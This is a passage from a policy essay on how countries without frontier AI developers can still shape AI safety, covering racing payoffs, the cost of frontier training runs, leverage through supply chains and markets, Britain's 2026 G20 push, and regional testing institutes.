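There is also a moral argument. People in Malawi bear some of the risk of a model built in California, though they had no say in creating it. At a minimum, their government should receive a warning when the developer learns of a danger to them, even if Malawi can offer nothing in return.

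The most serious objection is that more frontier developers could make AI development more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the claim that countries should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. It first sets out the payoffs as a supporter of racing would see them.

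| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

With these payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also raises the risk of disasters that would hurt the winner, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war. If that risk lowers a country's payoff from racing alone by more than one point, to below 3, the country does better to hold back as long as the other does too.

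The argument concerns great powers, mainly the United States and China, so applying it to a third or fourth country takes an extra step. If each frontier company has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, with four companies and about 11% with six. A cautious newcomer might add less risk than this, and might even set a better example, but one that came close to the leaders could add more by making them hurry.

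### Claims that need separate answers

Some of these arguments are compatible. Building a frontier model might both win a country more influence and make AI development more dangerous. A country might have a right to a warning and still not get one, as Australia found when OpenAI took weeks to report the breach of its health portal.

The fear of losing access is a better argument for economic independence than for better safety testing. If France had a frontier model, French hospitals and soldiers could keep using it after the United States cut off access to American models. But French testers still couldn't test the American models, which might be more dangerous.

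The restraint argument also treats building a model and having legal power over its developer as the same thing. Countries where frontier models are built usually have this power because governments regulate companies based in their territory. But a government with no relevant law may have little control over a frontier company based there, while the EU can set conditions for American models sold in Europe.

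Whether a country needs frontier development therefore depends on the activity.

| Activity | Is frontier development necessary? | Is it sufficient? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | No. Britain tests frontier models, and Singapore has led joint tests | No. China has frontier companies but no comparable state testing body | Yes, through experienced engineers and easier access |
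| Exchanging information | No. Kenya reports on models in Kiswahili, and Norway's seismologists supplied evidence on nuclear tests | No. China is outside the Network | Yes. The home government is likely to hear first |
| Deciding how to test | No. Canada, France and Singapore have helped write the Network's guidance | No, for the same reason as above | Slightly |
| Deciding what companies may sell in a country | No. The EU has binding rules | No. The government also needs a law | Slightly |
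| Deciding whether a foreign company trains or releases a model | No country can normally do this alone | No. China cannot block an American release | Yes, as something to offer in a negotiation |

The last row is the closest to what supporters of building frontier models have in mind. But a new frontier developer would give its government control over only one more company. The government would still have to bargain to influence the others, and a promise to restrain its own company would be one of several things it could offer.

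Of the ways to take part, information exchange depends least on building frontier models. Britain provided operational support for the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts helped prepare, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Countries that develop frontier AI have an advantage in receiving early warnings, but even they depend on developers. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, observed in March 2026 that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails. It recommends better channels between companies and governments, and direct links between national experts for use in a crisis. A country doesn't need to train its own models to join such links.

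### What joining the frontier would cost

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model with that much computation as of July 2026. The cost of training such a model is a rough guide to what it costs to become a frontier developer.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages half that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours:

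10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 56 million

Training one model at the legal threshold would cost about $170 million, assuming chips rent for $3 an hour. Finishing in 90 days would take about 26,000 chips, which would cost roughly $800 million to buy at 2025 prices. Even that would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers, which also run many experiments, serve millions of customers, and use methods they do not publish.

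To compete, a country would probably need something closer to the gigawatt data centres that American companies are building. A gigawatt could power about 700,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and the chips would cost about $22 billion at the same price.

| Option | What the estimate includes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at the SB 53 threshold | Rented chips | $170 million |
| A cluster able to do that run in 90 days | 26,000 chips | $800 million |
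| A gigawatt data centre | 700,000 chips, without buildings or power | $22 billion |
| A strong testing institute | 200 staff at $250,000 each, and as much again for computing and other costs | $100 million a year |
| A small testing institute | Four staff at $100,000 each, and $100,000 for computing | $500,000 a year |

The institute figures are assumptions, not published budgets, and chip prices vary, but the estimates would have to be very wrong to change the comparison. If the chips in the gigawatt data centre lasted five years, they would cost about $4.5 billion a year, or 45 times as much as the strong institute.

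Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a $170 million training run would cost between $1.4 billion and $7.3 billion after three years. They conclude that all but a handful of states can achieve only partial independence in AI. A country can control where models run and what data they see, but it is unlikely to train new ones as fast as the leaders do.

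Cheaper training methods could lower the cost of matching today's models, but they would help the leaders too. A country also can't quickly buy the experience of a team that has trained several generations of frontier models.

### Sharing the cost of a frontier model

Several countries could build a frontier model together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies in which allies would pool money for computing. The paper notes that even the leading AI companies need partnerships with the largest technology firms to pay for their computing clusters, so most countries could hardly build a frontier model alone.

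If ten countries split the $22 billion equally, each would pay $2.2 billion, which Japan or Germany could afford. But paying for a share of an American-led project would not guarantee a say in it. The partners would need written rights to see test results and to vote on what the project trained and released. Without those rights, they would only be buying access, which the American government might still be able to cut off.

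A project without the United States would avoid that problem but create others. Its members would have to agree on where to put the data centre, who could use the model and when it was safe to release. They would also add another competitor near the frontier. If their main aim were to influence safety decisions, they could probably gain more influence for less money by funding joint testing.

The case for pooling is stronger when the aim is independence. A shared European or allied model somewhat behind the frontier could keep public services running if access to American models were cut off. Because it would be less capable, it would also put less pressure on frontier developers to rush.

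### Bargaining without a frontier developer

Many people between the two camps think a country needs something others want, though not necessarily a frontier model. The Astralis Foundation takes this view in its 2026 funding call. It expects the first AI systems able to automate AI research to come from the United States or China, but argues that other countries "hold real cards", including the chip and robotics supply chains, capital, markets, diplomacy and skilled people.

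The table gives examples of how countries might use such advantages to make AI safer.

| Advantage | Who has it | What they could ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU, Japan, India | Outside testing before sale | The developer can keep the model out |
| Chip equipment and materials | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | A place in verification talks | Withholding supplies hurts the country's own firms, and existing chips keep working |
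| Data centre sites | The United Arab Emirates, Norway, Canada | Inspections and incident reports as conditions of a permit | The company can build elsewhere |
| Capital | Gulf states, Norway, Singapore | Safety terms in investment contracts | A small investor has little control |
| Talent | Britain, Canada, France | Staff exchanges and outside experts inside companies | Skilled people can move abroad |

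Winter-Levy and colleagues think supply-chain advantages are worth having in almost any future. How much these advantages matter depends on how fast AI progresses and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and a strong motive to restrict access to its best models. A country that supplies essential machines may then keep its access when others lose theirs.

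If the gap between open-weight and frontier models is small, a country needs less leverage, because its institute can learn most of what it needs from open-weight models. A government doesn't know how large the gap will be, but it can still identify its advantages early and negotiate before a crisis. For example, a government that issues data centre permits can demand much more from a company before construction than after the company has spent its money.

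Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four approaches: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share control with other countries, or use AI from several of them. All four could improve a country's access to AI, but aligning with a superpower could make the country less useful as a neutral tester.

### Doubts about leverage

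Critics question whether countries could use these advantages. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks a proposal by the policy writer Anton Leicht that European manufacturers partner with American AI companies. Leicht argues that the Americans would come to need European factories and industrial data, giving Europe leverage over them. Caffarra expects the manufacturers to become dependent instead, because once a factory runs on an American model, its owner will find it hard to switch and the AI company can raise its prices. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own technology, starting with computing power.

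This dispute is mainly about profits, but the same thing could happen in safety. A government whose hospitals and power stations depended on one company's model would hesitate to publish a damaging test of it. An exit plan, such as an open-weight model ready to replace the company's, would make the government's threats more believable and would cost much less than building a frontier model.

Leicht has doubts about a different kind of leverage, market leverage. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, he thinks the EU's AI Act has faltered, international agreements cannot bind the United States, and other countries should concentrate on how people use AI. The same study found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions are legally binding. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires model developers to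 carry out evaluations. Market leverage has therefore hardly been tried, so it is too early to say it has failed.

Researchers also disagree about how much European rules benefit other countries. Some argue that other countries gain little, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full safety paperwork only for Europe. Others argue that the EU's Code of Practice mostly concerns the model itself, so a company that makes it safer for Europeans makes it safer for everyone. The second argument seems stronger for testing. If European testers find a dangerous capability in a model also sold in Kenya, Kenyans can use the result, provided the EU publishes or shares it.

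Another difficulty is that governments want several things from AI companies. The Netherlands could use its position in chip equipment to seek better access for Dutch businesses, lower tariffs or a role in safety testing, but probably not all three at once. Most governments would be tempted to put business first. There is no clear example yet of a country threatening to restrict chip exports to obtain a safety test. Britain recovered its access in October 2026 through lobbying, apparently without making threats.

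### Britain's attempt to bring countries together

In September 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he warned that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

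In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Its December article, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), supported using the G20 presidency to seek worldwide protections against losing control of AI, but added that Britain needed the support of the United States and China.

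Middle powers can work together on evaluation and information exchange without either frontier state. They could agree to accept one another's test results, share incident reports and ask developers for the same access. A developer could easily ignore a request for access from a single country, but might find it harder to ignore ten governments with a large combined market.

Worldwide limits on AI development need the participation of the frontier states, and the American government has opposed creating new institutions. Three weeks before Burnham's offer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had said Washington would urge G20 members not to set up AI oversight bodies. A British presidency can put AI on the agenda and draft a text, but it cannot make the United States sign.

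Even so, the preparation could be useful. Chatham House suggested in its March paper that serious coordination may come only after an international AI crisis. If so, governments would have little time to design inspections or choose a testing body, and would probably turn to whatever already existed. They did something similar with nuclear test monitoring, drawing on a system that scientists had designed before there was a treaty.

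### Countries with neither leverage nor an institute

Most countries cannot threaten to withhold chips or close a large market, and many of them, such as Malawi and Laos, also have no testing body. Without a regional group, these countries depend on public reports and the goodwill of better-equipped governments.

Countries without frontier models can still do much to protect themselves at home. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that many successful intrusions exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Fixing these protects a country from AI-assisted attackers even when it knows nothing about the latest model. A ministry also doesn't need a frontier model to limit what an AI agent can reach on its network.

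Sharing the cost of an institute with neighbours would give these countries access to testers. Suppose a regional unit had 20 staff at $100,000 each and spent another $2 million on computing, translators and local reviewers. Its $4 million annual budget would be about $73,000 for each of the African Union's 55 members, or $364,000 for each of the 11 members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Equal shares would be unfair to the poorest members, but the total is small enough for a few richer members or an outside donor to cover.

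| Region | What it could share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A common law, a large market and the AI Office's testing powers | Small members act through the EU instead of having their own seats in the Network |
| ASEAN | Singapore's staff and software, with reviewers for languages such as Thai, Lao and Vietnamese | It cannot regulate companies directly, and Singapore could dominate |
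| African Union | Kenya's testing experience, and tests in languages that cross borders, such as Kiswahili and Hausa | It has little money of its own and cannot regulate companies directly |

The EU has gone furthest because its members gave it the power to make laws. Malta alone could not make OpenAI hand over a model, but the AI Office can demand one on behalf of all 27 members. ASEAN and the African Union are unlikely to receive similar powers soon, but their members could pass matching national laws so that a developer faced one set of requirements across each region. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting rules for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the twenty jurisdictions mentioned above, and other African governments could adapt those rules.

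Joint purchasing may be quicker. If fifteen African health ministries bought a chatbot together, they could insist on inspection rights and on tests in their patients' languages. The supplier would lose more by refusing them than by refusing Malawi alone.

Countries in a region could also share an emergency contact for AI incidents. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time staff, which a group of countries can supply much more easily than one small government can. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that past cyber crises show middle powers do better when they work together.

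Regional pooling can reproduce the inequality it is meant to reduce. If Singapore wrote every test and Laos only translated them, Laos would be in much the same position as Kenya in the early joint exercises. Rotating the leadership would help. Members would also need to agree in advance to let the unit publish findings that embarrass one of them, such as the failure of a government's own chatbot.
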